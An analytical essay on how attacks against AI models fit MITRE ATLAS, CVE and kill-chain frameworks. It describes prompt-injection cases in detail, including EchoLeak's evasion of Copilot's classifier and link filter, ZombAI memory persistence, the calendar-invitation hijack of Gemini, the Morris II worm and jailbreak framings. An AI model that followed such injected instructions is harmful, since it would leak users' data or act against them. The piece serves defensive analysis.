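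The argument therefore fails against ATT&CK, and against ATLAS to the extent that ATLAS copies ATT&CK's design. A table of adversary behaviour can include prompt injection for the same reason it can include logging in with a stolen password.

### Vulnerability records and severity scores

The objection is stronger against CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public list of individual vulnerabilities, each with an identifier called a CVE ID. MITRE leads the programme and lets other organisations, including software vendors, assign the identifiers.

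Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, explain how much depends on CVE identifiers. A scanner that finds a web server running Apache 2.2.31 can match that version to CVE-2017-9788 and alert the administrator to install a newer one. When US government rules require civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only entries with a CVE ID. This routine works best when a product has a version number and a later version without the flaw.

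Spring and colleagues ask what would happen if weaknesses in machine learning received CVE IDs. They distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which reduces the impact but leaves the code in place. They also sort vulnerabilities by whether they arise in a product's configuration, its code, a protocol that many products share, or an algorithm beneath those protocols. Most CVE IDs concern a product's code. The weaknesses that Spring and colleagues discuss are in the learning algorithm, so every model trained with it inherits them.

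The list already had an entry at that level, CVE-2004-2761, which covers the MD5 algorithm. MD5 computes a short fingerprint of a file, and attackers can produce two different files with the same fingerprint. Developers could respond by switching to another fingerprint algorithm. They had no comparable alternative to neural networks in March 2020, when the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to vulnerabilities, published a warning about weaknesses in those networks. Three people who helped write the warning also co-wrote the paper by Spring and colleagues.

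The warning covers all neural network classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the error. According to CERT/CC, if the network gives an input x the label y, an attacker can find an input x′ that differs from x by less than some amount ε but gets an entirely different label y′. In one demonstration on a closed course, stickers on the road surface made a Tesla change lanes.

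CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, which means training the network on manipulated inputs as well as ordinary ones. According to CERT/CC, this makes attacks much harder but does not guarantee that the model is safe. It also warned that some other proposals, such as cleaning up the input beforehand, fail against an attacker who knows about them.

CERT/CC's warning shows how poorly the standard form for reporting vulnerabilities fits this weakness. It lists no vendors, because the weakness isn't specific to anyone's product. Its severity score is 0 out of 10. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) calculates that score from answers about how an attacker reaches the system and how much the attack damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. CERT/CC left all those answers blank, since the damage depends on what the network is used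 for, such as transcribing speech or steering a car. Sorting warnings by score would put this one at the bottom, although it covers a large share of the world's neural networks.

NVIDIA, which publishes models and the software that runs them, argues that models should seldom receive CVE IDs, because the identifiers exist to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses" and most attacks exploit behaviour common to all models. Assigning an identifier to one model would only repeat that such attacks exist. NVIDIA compares the model to the database in an SQL injection attack. The database runs the query it receives, and the fault is in the application that let an attacker write the query. NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberately poisoned models, because the damage is tied to one file.

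One weakness in NVIDIA's comparison is that parameterised queries completely repair an application, but a developer who connects a model to incoming email has no equivalent fix. Attributing the fault to the application therefore doesn't make it fixable there. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in preventing vulnerability records from being issued for models, although its proposal would still allow them for its own frameworks. Even so, its practical test is sound: an identifier should help someone find the affected product and do something about it.

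The CVE Program has moved towards a similar position. Its rules, as Spring and colleagues quote them, contain no strict definition of a vulnerability, and the programme must treat something as a vulnerability if the product's owner considers it one. In January 2025 the CVE Board (2025) recorded that a working group was still drafting the programme's stance on AI. The Board's October minutes (CVE Board, 2025) mention a draft playbook covering prompt injection and flaws in loading model files. They also record the working group's view that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

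CWE had less trouble, because it lists types of weakness and an entry doesn't need a product or a fix. It has included prompt injection since version 4.16. The entry grew out of a June 2024 submission from a researcher at the security firm Praetorian. CIRCL's *CWE-1427*, which reproduces the entry, states that a model often cannot distinguish malicious prompt language from any other. But CWE classifies prompt injection under command injection, a comparison that David C considers dangerous because it leads developers to expect a fix.

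Cattell and Ghosh (2024) argue that a reported issue in a model has to meet a threshold of statistical validity, since one bad answer may be a fluke. They want to adapt the existing process for disclosing vulnerabilities to issues like these. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* describes FLARE-AI, a system that now provides part of such a process. It passes reports of flaws in AI to CERT/CC, whose experts review them and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the companies affected.

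### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, an attack on the commercial assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, got a CVE ID, a high severity score and a patch, although it relied on prompt injection. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. Researchers at the security firm Aim found and named the attack, and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finalised the patch in May, and Aim published its findings in June.

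*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) traces how data reaches the model in an attack on Copilot. An attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions for Copilot, repeated under headings on many topics. The employee doesn't have to open it. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot searches the mailbox and company files for relevant material. The range of headings makes the search more likely to pick up the email. Copilot then passes the attacker's email and the company's confidential material to the model together.

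The instructions tell the model to put sensitive information into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's screen tries to load the image, a request containing the information goes to that address. Microsoft had defences against this, but Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that the email evaded both a classifier meant to catch injected instructions and a filter that removes links from Copilot's answers. McHugh explains that the attacker wrote the link in a format the filter missed. Copilot could load images only from approved addresses, but one of them belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched pages on request, and this service passed the information to the attacker's server.

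In this route, Copilot already had permission to read the confidential files, and the attacker gained no access beyond Copilot's own. He got Copilot to use its permission on his behalf, which makes Copilot a confused deputy. Aim calls this an "LLM Scope Violation", which SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) explains as manipulating a model into leaking information beyond its intended context.

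Microsoft registered EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives it a severity score of 9.3 and reports no evidence that anyone had used the attack maliciously. CERT/CC's warning about neural networks scored 0, though both problems stem from a general weakness of learned models. The attacks differ, but so did the information available for scoring them. EchoLeak's scorer knew which product was affected, what data it could reach and how the data got out.

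GCVE's (2025) copy of the record labels Copilot an exclusively hosted service. Microsoft runs it on its own computers, so customers had nothing to install, and the ID served to inform them. The advisory describes the problem as "AI command injection" and doesn't name the component that Microsoft changed. Microsoft could have stopped this particular attack without changing the model, either by making the filter recognize the overlooked link format or by removing the Teams service from the approved list.

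No such repair changes how the model reads a prompt. Some seven months after the patch, David C wrote that current language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, recognised a pattern he had seen in a dozen products. He expects it wherever a system combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. EchoLeak was therefore a patchable vulnerability in Copilot that depended on a weakness in the model, and only the vulnerability was fixed.

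### Closing a path, retraining the model, limiting its powers

People who say that a company has "fixed" a prompt injection can mean three different things.

The company may have closed a path through which data could leave. If Microsoft removes the Teams service from the list of approved addresses, no wording in any email can send data out through it. The repair is as certain as a conventional patch, and an engineer can confirm it by testing that one address. The repair doesn't close other paths, which an assistant has if it can send email or post comments on a public website. The company has to find each one.

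The company may have retrained the model so that it follows injected instructions less often. This helps on every path, including those that nobody has discovered, and the improvement can be large, as Anthropic's results show. But retraining only lowers the probability that the model follows an injected instruction, and an attacker who tries new wordings may raise it again. In Spring and colleagues' terms, retraining a model against prompt injection is a mitigation, even when it ships as a new version.

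Or the company may have limited what the system can do after an injection succeeds. David C says that designers should focus more on such limits and not just try to keep malicious content away from the model. He advises developers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use, and to restrict the tools with ordinary code that doesn't depend on the model's decisions. He likes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would lose access to confidential files, because the stranger has no access to them. Had Copilot worked this way, the EchoLeak email could still have hijacked the model, but the model would have had no confidential data to leak.

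That protection makes agents less useful. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* quotes the rule's author as saying it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". For example, an assistant that loses access to the calendar whenever it opens a stranger's email can't check whether the user is free for a meeting the stranger proposes.

Some designs try to keep more of the usefulness. David C cites a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, as one of the first major publications of this kind. In their design, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. Another model, which has no access to tools, reads the emails or web pages. Ordinary code carries out the plan and checks where each piece of data came from before passing it to a tool. Like a parameterised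 query, the design fixes the structure of the task before any untrusted text arrives. When Debenedetti and colleagues tested it in AgentDojo, the simulated office that CAISI also used, the protected agent completed most tasks, but fewer than an unprotected one. Such a design has most trouble when the user wants the text to steer the assistant, for example when he asks it to do whatever a colleague's email requests.

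Limiting a model's actions also doesn't help when its answer is itself the harm. The recruiter's model can give a bad candidate a high score without any tools, and a malware detector that labels a malicious file harmless has already done what the attacker wanted. In those cases a company can retrain the model, have a person check important answers, or stop relying on the model for that decision.

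### What a listed mitigation promises

Although the original argument fails, a weaker objection still holds. Matrix entries list mitigations by name, without distinguishing measures that block an attack permanently from those that make it less likely to succeed until attackers adapt. MITRE's definition for ATT&CK encourages readers to expect the permanent kind, since it describes mitigations as configurations, tools or processes that "can prevent" a technique from working or achieving the desired outcome. Someone who reads an ATLAS entry with the same expectation could install a filter for injected prompts and mark the technique as dealt with.

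Before EchoLeak, Microsoft protected Copilot with a classifier for injected instructions, a filter for links and a list of approved addresses. An auditor checking Copilot against a list of mitigations could have marked all three as present, but EchoLeak got past them with a single email.

MITRE gives a partial answer in its design paper, where it tells users not to treat ATT&CK as a checklist, calls coverage of every technique unrealistic and allows that some techniques may have no mitigation. Conventional mitigations are often partial too. Training employees to recognise phishing reduces the number who click, but security teams know that some still will. They have had decades to learn this about phishing, but David C finds that even experienced web developers don't yet understand prompt injection well. He advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" it.

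MITRE could fix this with little work by stating beside each mitigation whether it closes an attack path, makes the attack less likely to work or limits the damage afterwards. This wouldn't require a new layout or a success rate that goes out of date. For Copilot, the classifier would carry the label "less likely", so readers would know to ask what an attacker could reach when it fails.

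## Whether attacks on models have stages

The EchoLeak attacker needed only one email, but an analyst who entered the attack in ATLAS would still spread it over several columns. Critics see a mismatch here, and their argument has two premises:

1. The columns of a tactic matrix present an attack as separate steps toward separate goals.
2. Many attacks on models reach their goal in one inference.
3. So the columns describe steps that don't exist.

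An attack on a model can take a single step, whereas an intruder in a company network has to get in, find the right server, obtain a password for it and copy the files out. Someone who wants to fool an image classifier only has to submit a doctored photo, and the attack is over once the classifier gives the wrong label. A jailbreak of a plain chatbot can be just as short. The user writes one message that asks the model to play a character who answers everything, adds the forbidden question and reads the reply. Neither attack involves moving between machines or setting up a lasting way in.

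The second premise is true of the moment such an attack succeeds, but it leaves out how the attacker found an input that works. In February 2020 a Microsoft team tested a new product that runs AI models on local devices, and MITRE lists five steps for the exercise. The team read about the model, obtained the public model Microsoft had based it on, and queried a public version. It then built a program that kept altering an image, in ways people could not see, until the model misjudged it. The team fed the finished image to the target only in the fifth step.

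Looking only at the last inference also leaves out earlier failed attempts. In November 2024, an AI agent called Freysa lost about $47,000 in cryptocurrency to a prompt injection that needed only one inference but was, according to Brodt and colleagues, the 482nd attempt.

### The Cylance bypass

A 2019 evasion attack shows that much of an attack can be preparation. Cylance sold antivirus software that used machine learning to decide whether a file was malicious. According to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers trick AI-based antivirus into accepting malicious files*, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the security firm Skylight Cyber got the software to accept malware without altering the malware's own code. MITRE divides the attack into six steps, each under a different tactic.

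| Tactic in ATLAS | What the researchers did | Contact with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Read Cylance's public talks and patent filings | None |
| AI Model Access | Got access to the antivirus software | A copy to experiment on |
| Discovery | Turned on detailed logging, which revealed how the software scored files | Ran the model and read its scores |
| Resource Development | Worked out which features helped or hurt a file's score, and found a second model that could overrule the first | Studied the scores |
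| AI Attack Staging | Combined features of harmless files with malware | None |
| Defense Evasion | Got the altered malware past the detector | One inference per file |

Only the last of the six steps would involve a victim's copy of the software. The other five are preparation, which an attacker could complete on his own computer. The critic is therefore right about what a victim would see, but the researchers did have to carry out all six steps, as MITRE says.

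AVID (2023), a public database of weaknesses in AI systems, classifies the same case much more briefly, as an adversarial example (an input designed to fool a model) at the deployment stage. According to AVID, the researchers had created a universal bypass string, a piece of text that makes the detector accept a malicious file when appended to it, so the preparation needs doing only once. CPO Magazine reported that the method got all ten of the most common malware programs and 83% of the top 384 past the detector. A second attacker who obtained the string could skip the first four steps, append it to his own malware and run the file.

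The number of steps in the attack thus depends on whose work one counts. This is also true of conventional attacks, since a criminal who buys a finished exploit skips the work of writing it. The first two phases of Lockheed Martin's kill chain, studying the target and building the malware, happen largely out of the defender's sight too. An objection to columns for preparation would therefore also apply to conventional security.

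The better test is whether the columns correspond to actions that have different purposes, can happen at different times and give a defender different places to look. The Cylance steps clearly meet the first two conditions. Whether they meet the third depends on who the defender is. A company that runs the antivirus software can't see an attacker studying logs on another computer, but Cylance could have stopped the logs from revealing the scores.

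Another ATLAS case has the same weakness. Researchers at Silent Break Security noticed that Proofpoint's email filter left its scores in the headers of the messages it checked. They collected the scores, trained their own copy of the model on them and used the copy to find words that made an email look safe, such as "calculation" and "asset". In both cases the Discovery step points to a specific change the vendor could make, but is little help to an analyst at the victim's company who has just received an alert.

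### The order of steps in ATLAS

Defenders of the matrix can answer critics with MITRE's statement that tactics are unordered and need not all occur in one intrusion. A one-step attack would then appear in only one column. But some of MITRE's ATLAS definitions suggest a sequence. MITRE describes Reconnaissance and Resource Development as helping with "other phases of the adversary lifecycle", and associates Discovery with gathering information after a compromise.

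Each of MITRE's case studies has its own order of tactics, which MITRE records by linking each step to the next. In the Cylance case, Discovery came before anyone had compromised anything, and Resource Development came after Discovery. The Proofpoint case begins with Discovery and has no Reconnaissance step.

A Microsoft exercise against one of its own Azure cloud services departs even further from the usual left-to-right order. The team logged in with a valid account, found the model file and training data, and took them out of the network in the fourth of eight steps. It used the stolen model to prepare deceptive inputs offline. It queried the live model only after that, to check that the inputs worked, and then used them to disrupt the service. The team used exfiltration, which looks like the end of an intrusion, to prepare its attack on the model.

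In practice, MITRE treats the tactics as unordered, even if its definitions suggest otherwise. This answers the objection that attacks skip columns or go through them in the wrong order, but not the objection that several columns describe the same act.

In August 2024, researchers at the security firm Zenity sent an email to a company that used Microsoft 365 Copilot. The email gave false bank details for a supplier and was worded to make Copilot retrieve it when an employee asked how to pay that supplier. It also contained instructions for Copilot to ignore all other sources and to cite the email as though it were a trustworthy document. In ATLAS, MITRE breaks this attack into fourteen steps and prints the email's text in six colours to show which passages belong to which techniques.

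Some of the fourteen steps cover preparation and the possible loss of money, but the attacker delivered the whole attack in one email. The passage with the false bank details and the passage about citations arrived together, so a security team couldn't have let in the first and stopped the second later.

ATT&CK also puts several labels on one action, as with APT28's theft of credentials, so the critics' first premise is only half right. Each column represents a goal, and one action can serve several goals. Readers can easily mistake the labels for separate events when a table lists them side by side.

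### The Promptware Kill Chain

Brodt and colleagues, who include the security writer Bruce Schneier, attack the second premise. In their view prompt injection is usually only the first step of a longer operation that resembles a malware campaign. They call the malicious input promptware, and in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, from January 2026, they divide its work into seven stages:

1. **Initial Access.** The malicious instructions enter the model's input through direct or indirect prompt injection.
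2. **Privilege Escalation.** The instructions jailbreak the model. In one attack on the code editor Cursor, the instructions asked for "apples", which they defined as long strings beginning with "eyJ". The model then searched for credentials that it might not have looked for by name.
3. **Reconnaissance.** The hijacked model reveals which data, tools and services it can reach. Conventional attackers usually do this before they get in.
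4. **Persistence.** The instructions survive beyond one inference, for example in a mailbox that the assistant searches or in its saved memory.
5. **Command and Control.** The model keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker, who can change the attack's aim while it is under way.
6. **Lateral Movement.** The attack spreads to other applications, devices or users.
7. **Actions on Objective.** The attacker gets what he came for, such as data, money, surveillance or the ability to run code.

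Brodt and colleagues applied the stages to 36 incidents and studies. They published the following counts, to which the last column adds an average.

| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three | Four | Five | Six or seven | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 2025–2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 3.8 |

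By this count, 22 of the 36 cases had at least four stages. The paper's abstract gives at least 21 and its introduction at least 15. The figure of 15 matches the number for 2025–2026 alone, so it may have come from that row. The discrepancy matters little to the argument, since even 15 such cases would be too many to dismiss as exceptions.

The evidence that attacks are getting longer is weaker. Brodt and colleagues point out that the number of attacks with four or more stages rose from zero in 2023 to seven in 2024 and fifteen in 2025–2026, but the total number of cases also rose. The share of attacks with four or more stages rose from 58% in 2024 to 71% in 2025–2026, and the average attack grew by only a fifth of a stage. Most of the apparent growth comes from comparing later years with the three cases from 2023.

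They also call persistence and lateral movement standard parts of these attacks. Persistence appears in 12 of the 21 latest cases, which roughly supports the description, but lateral movement appears in only 8.

Many of the 36 cases are demonstrations by security researchers, who have good reason to show how far an attack can go. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot at home with one message is unlikely to publish a report. The table therefore shows that attacks with several stages work against real products, but not what share of all attacks on models have several stages.

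Command and control through prompts alone is still rare, with two cases out of 36. In ChatGPT ZombAI, from October 2024, a malicious web page got ChatGPT to save an instruction in its long-term memory. At the start of each conversation, ChatGPT was to visit a numbered page on GitHub, follow the command there and add one to the number. The attacker could post new commands at any time. In Reprompt, from January 2026, Microsoft's Copilot kept fetching new prompts from the attacker's server during a session.

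Several other attacks in the survey achieved remote control more conventionally. A prompt injection got an AI agent to run code that installed ordinary malware, which then persisted on the system and communicated with the attacker. The attackers used the model only to get in, so ATT&CK's columns should fit the rest of such an attack well, since it is an ordinary network intrusion.

### Stages, inputs and points of intervention

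The counts are hard to interpret because a stage in this framework isn't necessarily a separate action. Every case in the survey has an initial access stage and an objective, since an attack has to enter the system somehow and achieve something. Even an attack that consists of one message and one reply therefore has at least two stages.

The counts in the table add up to 136 stages, and 72 of those are these two compulsory ones. Brodt and colleagues also count 18 stages of persistence, 11 of lateral movement and two of command and control. The remaining 33, about half of the optional stages, are privilege escalation and reconnaissance. Privilege escalation often consists of a few sentences in the same text the attacker used to gain access.

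It helps to count three things separately:

- A **stage** is a purpose that some part of the attack serves.
- An **input** is something the attacker supplies to the system, such as an email or a web page.
- A **point of intervention** is a place and moment at which a defender could stop the attack.

The critics' argument is about inputs and inferences, and the Promptware Kill Chain counts stages. A defender cares most about points of intervention.

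Brodt and colleagues count five stages in the calendar-invitation attack on Google Assistant, which Nassi, Cohen and Yair published in August 2025. The attacker sends the victim a Google Calendar invitation with instructions in its title. In them, the attacker tells Gemini, the model behind the assistant, that it is now a "hyperlink opening agent" and must wait until the user types "thank you" or "great", then open a link to a Zoom video call. Later the victim asks about upcoming meetings, and the assistant reads the title along with the other events. When the victim thanks the assistant, it opens Zoom, and the call streams video of the victim to the attacker.

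Brodt and colleagues count the invitation as initial access and the new role it gives the model as privilege escalation. They count the invitation's place in the calendar as persistence, the jump from the calendar to Zoom as lateral movement, and the video as the objective. The model read only one input from the attacker. A defender would have about four chances to stop the attack: when the calendar stores a stranger's invitation, when the model reads the title, when the assistant tries to open the link, and when Zoom turns on the camera. Privilege escalation doesn't add another chance, because the words that change the model's role are in the same title as the rest of the attacker's text.

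Morris II, a worm that Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built in 2024 to attack AI email assistants, also has five stages. The attacker sends an email containing instructions for the assistant to copy those instructions, along with the user's private data, into its output. The mail system stores the email in a database that the assistant searches for relevant past messages. When the user later asks for help with a new email, the assistant may retrieve the malicious one and follow its instructions. Its draft then contains both the private data and a copy of the instructions. Once the draft is sent, it can infect the recipient's assistant.

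Morris II persists only as long as the search keeps finding the malicious email. Brodt and colleagues note that such searches tend to favour recent messages, so newer mail gradually pushes that email out of the results. An instruction in ChatGPT's saved memory, by contrast, enters every new conversation.

A defender can look for the worm in about three places in each mailbox: the stored email, the text the assistant retrieves, and the outgoing draft. Spreading the worm and leaking the data are separate stages, but both happen in that draft, so blocking the draft stops both. Brodt and colleagues describe one method that compares the model's input with its output and looks for copied instructions.

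The table below compares these two attacks with ChatGPT ZombAI. The stage counts come from Brodt and colleagues. The other two columns are new counts based on their descriptions, and another analyst could reasonably split or merge some of the points.

| Attack | Stages | Inputs from the attacker | Points of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar invitation | 5 | 1 | 4: storing the invitation, reading its title, opening the link, turning on the camera |
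| Morris II | 5 | 1, however many mailboxes it reaches | 3 per mailbox: storing the email, retrieving it, sending the draft |
| ChatGPT ZombAI | 5 | 2 or more: the web page and each later command | 4: reading the page, saving the memory, fetching a command, sending data out |

Each attack has more than one point where a defender can intervene, though fewer such points than stages. The critics are therefore wrong about these attacks, even though two of the attacks needed only one input. The later steps happen at other times and in other parts of the system, where a defender can block them. ChatGPT ZombAI is the most like a conventional intrusion, because the attacker stays involved and keeps sending commands.

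The difference between an attack's stages and the points where defenders can intervene matters when planning several layers of defence. If each layer independently catches half of the attacks that reach it, about 3% of attacks get through five layers (0.5^5) and 12.5% get through three (0.5^3). A company that mistook Morris II's five stages for five separate chances to stop it would underestimate its risk by a factor of four if it really had only three.

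The real figure could be worse, because this one assumes that the checks fail independently. If the company uses the same classifier on incoming email and retrieved text, wording that gets past the first check will probably get past the second.

### Two descriptions of Morris II

Stage counts are also useful only if different analysts would get similar counts for the same attack. Morris II is a partial test of this, because MITRE and Brodt et al. have both classified it.

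| Part of the attack | MITRE, in ATLAS | Brodt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Testing prompts on a public model | AI Model Access, then Execution | Not a stage |
| The email enters the assistant's database | Execution | Initial Access and Persistence |
| The retrieved instructions take over the assistant | Execution | Privilege Escalation |
| The output contains a copy of the instructions | Persistence | Lateral Movement |
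| The output leaks private data | Exfiltration, then Impact | Actions on Objective |

Each classification uses five labels, but they share only Persistence. *The Promptware Kill Chain* uses it for the email waiting in the database, while MITRE uses it for the instructions copying themselves. A poor understanding of the attack can't explain the difference, since Ben Nassi co-wrote both *The Promptware Kill Chain* and the Morris II study.

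Part of the difference comes from the frameworks. ATLAS had no Lateral Movement column when MITRE first published the case in March 2025; MITRE added one that October. MITRE last revised the case in March 2026 and still lists the copying under Persistence. It defines Persistence as maintaining a foothold and Lateral Movement as gaining control of other systems, so a worm that copies itself into other people's mailboxes seems to fit Lateral Movement better.

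Similar cases can also get different labels within ATLAS. In two cases, researchers got harmful content past security software that uses machine learning, Cylance's malware detector in one and Proofpoint's email filter in the other. MITRE records the same technique for both, but it puts the Cylance bypass under Defense Evasion and the Proofpoint bypass under Impact. Its definition of Defense Evasion, avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, would cover both.

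These examples show that analysts who know the subject well can reach different answers from the same written definitions, but they don't measure how often this happens.

The number of stages also depends on how finely the framework divides an attack. An earlier version of *The Promptware Kill Chain* had five stages. It had no separate reconnaissance stage and treated command and control as the most advanced form of persistence. An attack with both persistence and command and control would have one stage fewer under that version, even though the attacker did the same things.

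Brodt and colleagues concede that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time, and that the boundaries between stages aren't always sharp. They offer the framework as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". That is a reasonable defence of the seven stages as a set of questions to ask about an attack, but a less convincing one of the table, because a count of thirteen cases with four stages and nine with five is meaningful only if the boundaries are fairly firm.

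### How the target affects the number of steps

Much of the disagreement about stages comes from people thinking of different targets. A malware detector takes a file and returns a verdict. It has no mailbox where an attacker could leave instructions, and it can't open other applications. An attack on the detector itself therefore ends with the wrong verdict, though the malware may go on to do much more. A chatbot without memory or tools is similar. For these systems, the critics' second premise holds at the moment of harm, and most of the other columns that apply describe preparation.

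An assistant that reads email, saves memories and opens other programs gives an attacker more to do after the first inference. Brodt and colleagues argue that an application is safer if it offers an attacker no way to persist, no route to other systems and no powerful actions. As companies give models more of these abilities, they make attacks with several steps possible. The argument that attacks on models have no stages was largely right about chatbots in 2023, but it is much weaker for such assistants.

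Defences can also add steps to an attack. Some developers limit which tools an assistant may use during the inference in which it reads untrusted text. Attackers responded with delayed tool invocation, in which they plant an instruction for the model to act later, when the user says something particular. This is why the calendar invitation attack took effect only after the victim said "thank you". Without such a limit, the attacker might have been able to open Zoom as soon as the assistant read the invitation's title.

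The extra step gives the defender another chance to stop the attack. When the user types "thank you", ordinary code can check whether the assistant is about to open a link the user never asked for. It could also require the user's confirmation before the assistant opens any link from a stranger's invitation.

Brodt and colleagues recommend defences of this kind. Like David C, they advise developers to assume that malicious instructions will get in. In their review of defences, they found three types against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance, which suggests that researchers have given the later stages less attention.

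A security team can follow this advice without agreeing on how many stages an attack has. The team needs to trace where malicious text goes in its system and what the model can do after reading it. For an email assistant exposed to a worm like Morris II, the team would start with the database that stores incoming mail, then decide what must happen before a draft is sent.

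## Whether a jailbreak is a security breach or misuse

A worm like Morris II spreads to people who have done nothing except use their email. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot into writing forbidden text hasn't broken into anything. ATLAS has entries for both attacks, and some critics think a matrix made for security teams suits only the worm.

In a security breach, someone overrides the authority of a system's owner or users over the system or its data, and the owner or users bear the harm. In misuse, someone entitled to use a system uses it for a purpose its provider forbids. For example, a burglar who forces the door of a flat commits a breach, while a tenant who runs an illegal casino in his own flat misuses it, which a better lock wouldn't prevent. One person can do both, as when the tenant uses his key to the building to rob a neighbour.

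### Willison's definitions and OWASP's

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, complained in March 2024 that people were using it for jailbreaks. In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, he defines prompt injection as an attack on an application built on a language model. The attack works because the application joins untrusted input to a trusted prompt written by its developer, and an attack that doesn't involve this joining isn't prompt injection. He defines jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into the model itself.

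These definitions depend on what the attacker targets, not on who the attacker is. An authorized user's instructions therefore count as prompt injection if they override the developer's prompt. Many chat applications keep some of their safety rules in that prompt, and Willison accepts that people can sometimes jailbreak a model through prompt injection.

Willison insists on distinguishing jailbreaking from prompt injection because the stakes differ. The most common risk he saw from jailbreaking was embarrassment, when someone gets a model to write something offensive and posts a screenshot. The worst case was that a model would help a user commit a crime they couldn't have managed alone, and in 2024 he knew of no real example. The damage from prompt injection depends on what the application can do. Making a translation program talk like a pirate does little harm, but an attacker who takes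 over an assistant with access to someone's email can steal from it.

Confusing prompt injection with jailbreaking can also lead a company to buy the wrong defence. Willison imagines a filter that a vendor sells as protection against prompt injection but has trained on jailbreaks. It blocks a user who asks for a napalm recipe as a bedtime story from his grandmother, but lets through an email telling an assistant to forward the latest sales figures to an outside address. The email isn't offensive, and the user might give the same order himself. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) adds that developers who take prompt injection to mean jailbreaking often ignore it, since they don't mind if a model embarrasses the company that made it.

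The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, draws the boundary by effect instead. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines the vulnerability as a prompt changing the model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. The results can include harmful content and unauthorised access. According to a summary by Real Python, a site for programmers, OWASP treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the attacker gets the model to disregard its safety protocols entirely.

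OWASP still recommends different remedies for prompt injection and jailbreaks. According to *LLM01:2025 プロンプトインジェクション (Prompt Injection)*, a Japanese translation of the entry, developers can reduce prompt injection through safeguards in the system prompt and in how they handle input, but preventing jailbreaks requires continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model can add those safeguards itself but depends on the model's maker for many of the updates.

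### The case against one entry for jailbreaks

The critics' objection to how a matrix handles jailbreaks can be put in three steps:

1. A tactic matrix assumes an adversary who acts against a system's owner or users.
2. In many jailbreaks the attacker is the user, and the harm falls on outsiders or on no one.
3. So one entry for jailbreaks covers two problems that need different responders.

MITRE's wording supports the claim about adversaries. All sixteen tactic definitions in the July 2026 release of ATLAS begin with "The adversary is". MITRE defines Impact as an attempt to manipulate, interrupt, destroy or erode confidence in "your AI systems and data", where "your" refers to the organisation that runs them.

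But one technique under Impact, External Harms, is broader than the column's definition. It covers damage to an organisation's finances or reputation, to its users and to society at large. It still concerns an adversary who abuses access to a victim's system, but the people harmed may have no connection with that system. ATLAS therefore includes harm to outsiders, so the critics' first premise is too strong.

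Their second premise is right, most clearly for models that anyone can download. The ATLAS entry *LLM Jailbreak* includes changing a model's parameters or removing its safety mechanisms. Someone who downloads a model and retrains his copy to stop refusing requests has not attacked anyone's computer or overridden anyone's authority over a system. If he later uses the copy to write fraudulent emails, his victims are the recipients, who may never have used the model.

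ATLAS lists LLM Jailbreak separately from LLM Prompt Injection. Pillar Security's *the terminology problem causing security teams real risks* overlooks this when it says ATLAS, like OWASP, classes jailbreaks under prompt injection. The claim has some basis, though. MITRE also counts a user's attempt to get harmful content out of a model as direct prompt injection, so an analyst could defend either label for the same message.

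PromptRiskDB's copy of the jailbreak entry lists two tactics, Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation. According to MITRE, an adversary may jailbreak a model to evade its guidelines and obtain information or harmful content, or to escalate privileges so they can use the model's tools for their own purposes.

The tactics don't make the distinction critics want between jailbreaks that are misuse and jailbreaks that are breaches. They would if misuse went under Defense Evasion and breaches under Privilege Escalation, but MITRE's examples of Defense Evasion include both leaking data and writing phishing messages. Someone who sees only the Defense Evasion label can't tell whether a company has lost confidential files or a customer has obtained a forbidden text.

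Defense Evasion is an odd category for jailbreaks. MITRE defines the tactic in terms of security software, but a chatbot does not detect intruders when it declines a request. MITRE has extended the tactic to include getting around a refusal without changing the tactic's definition.

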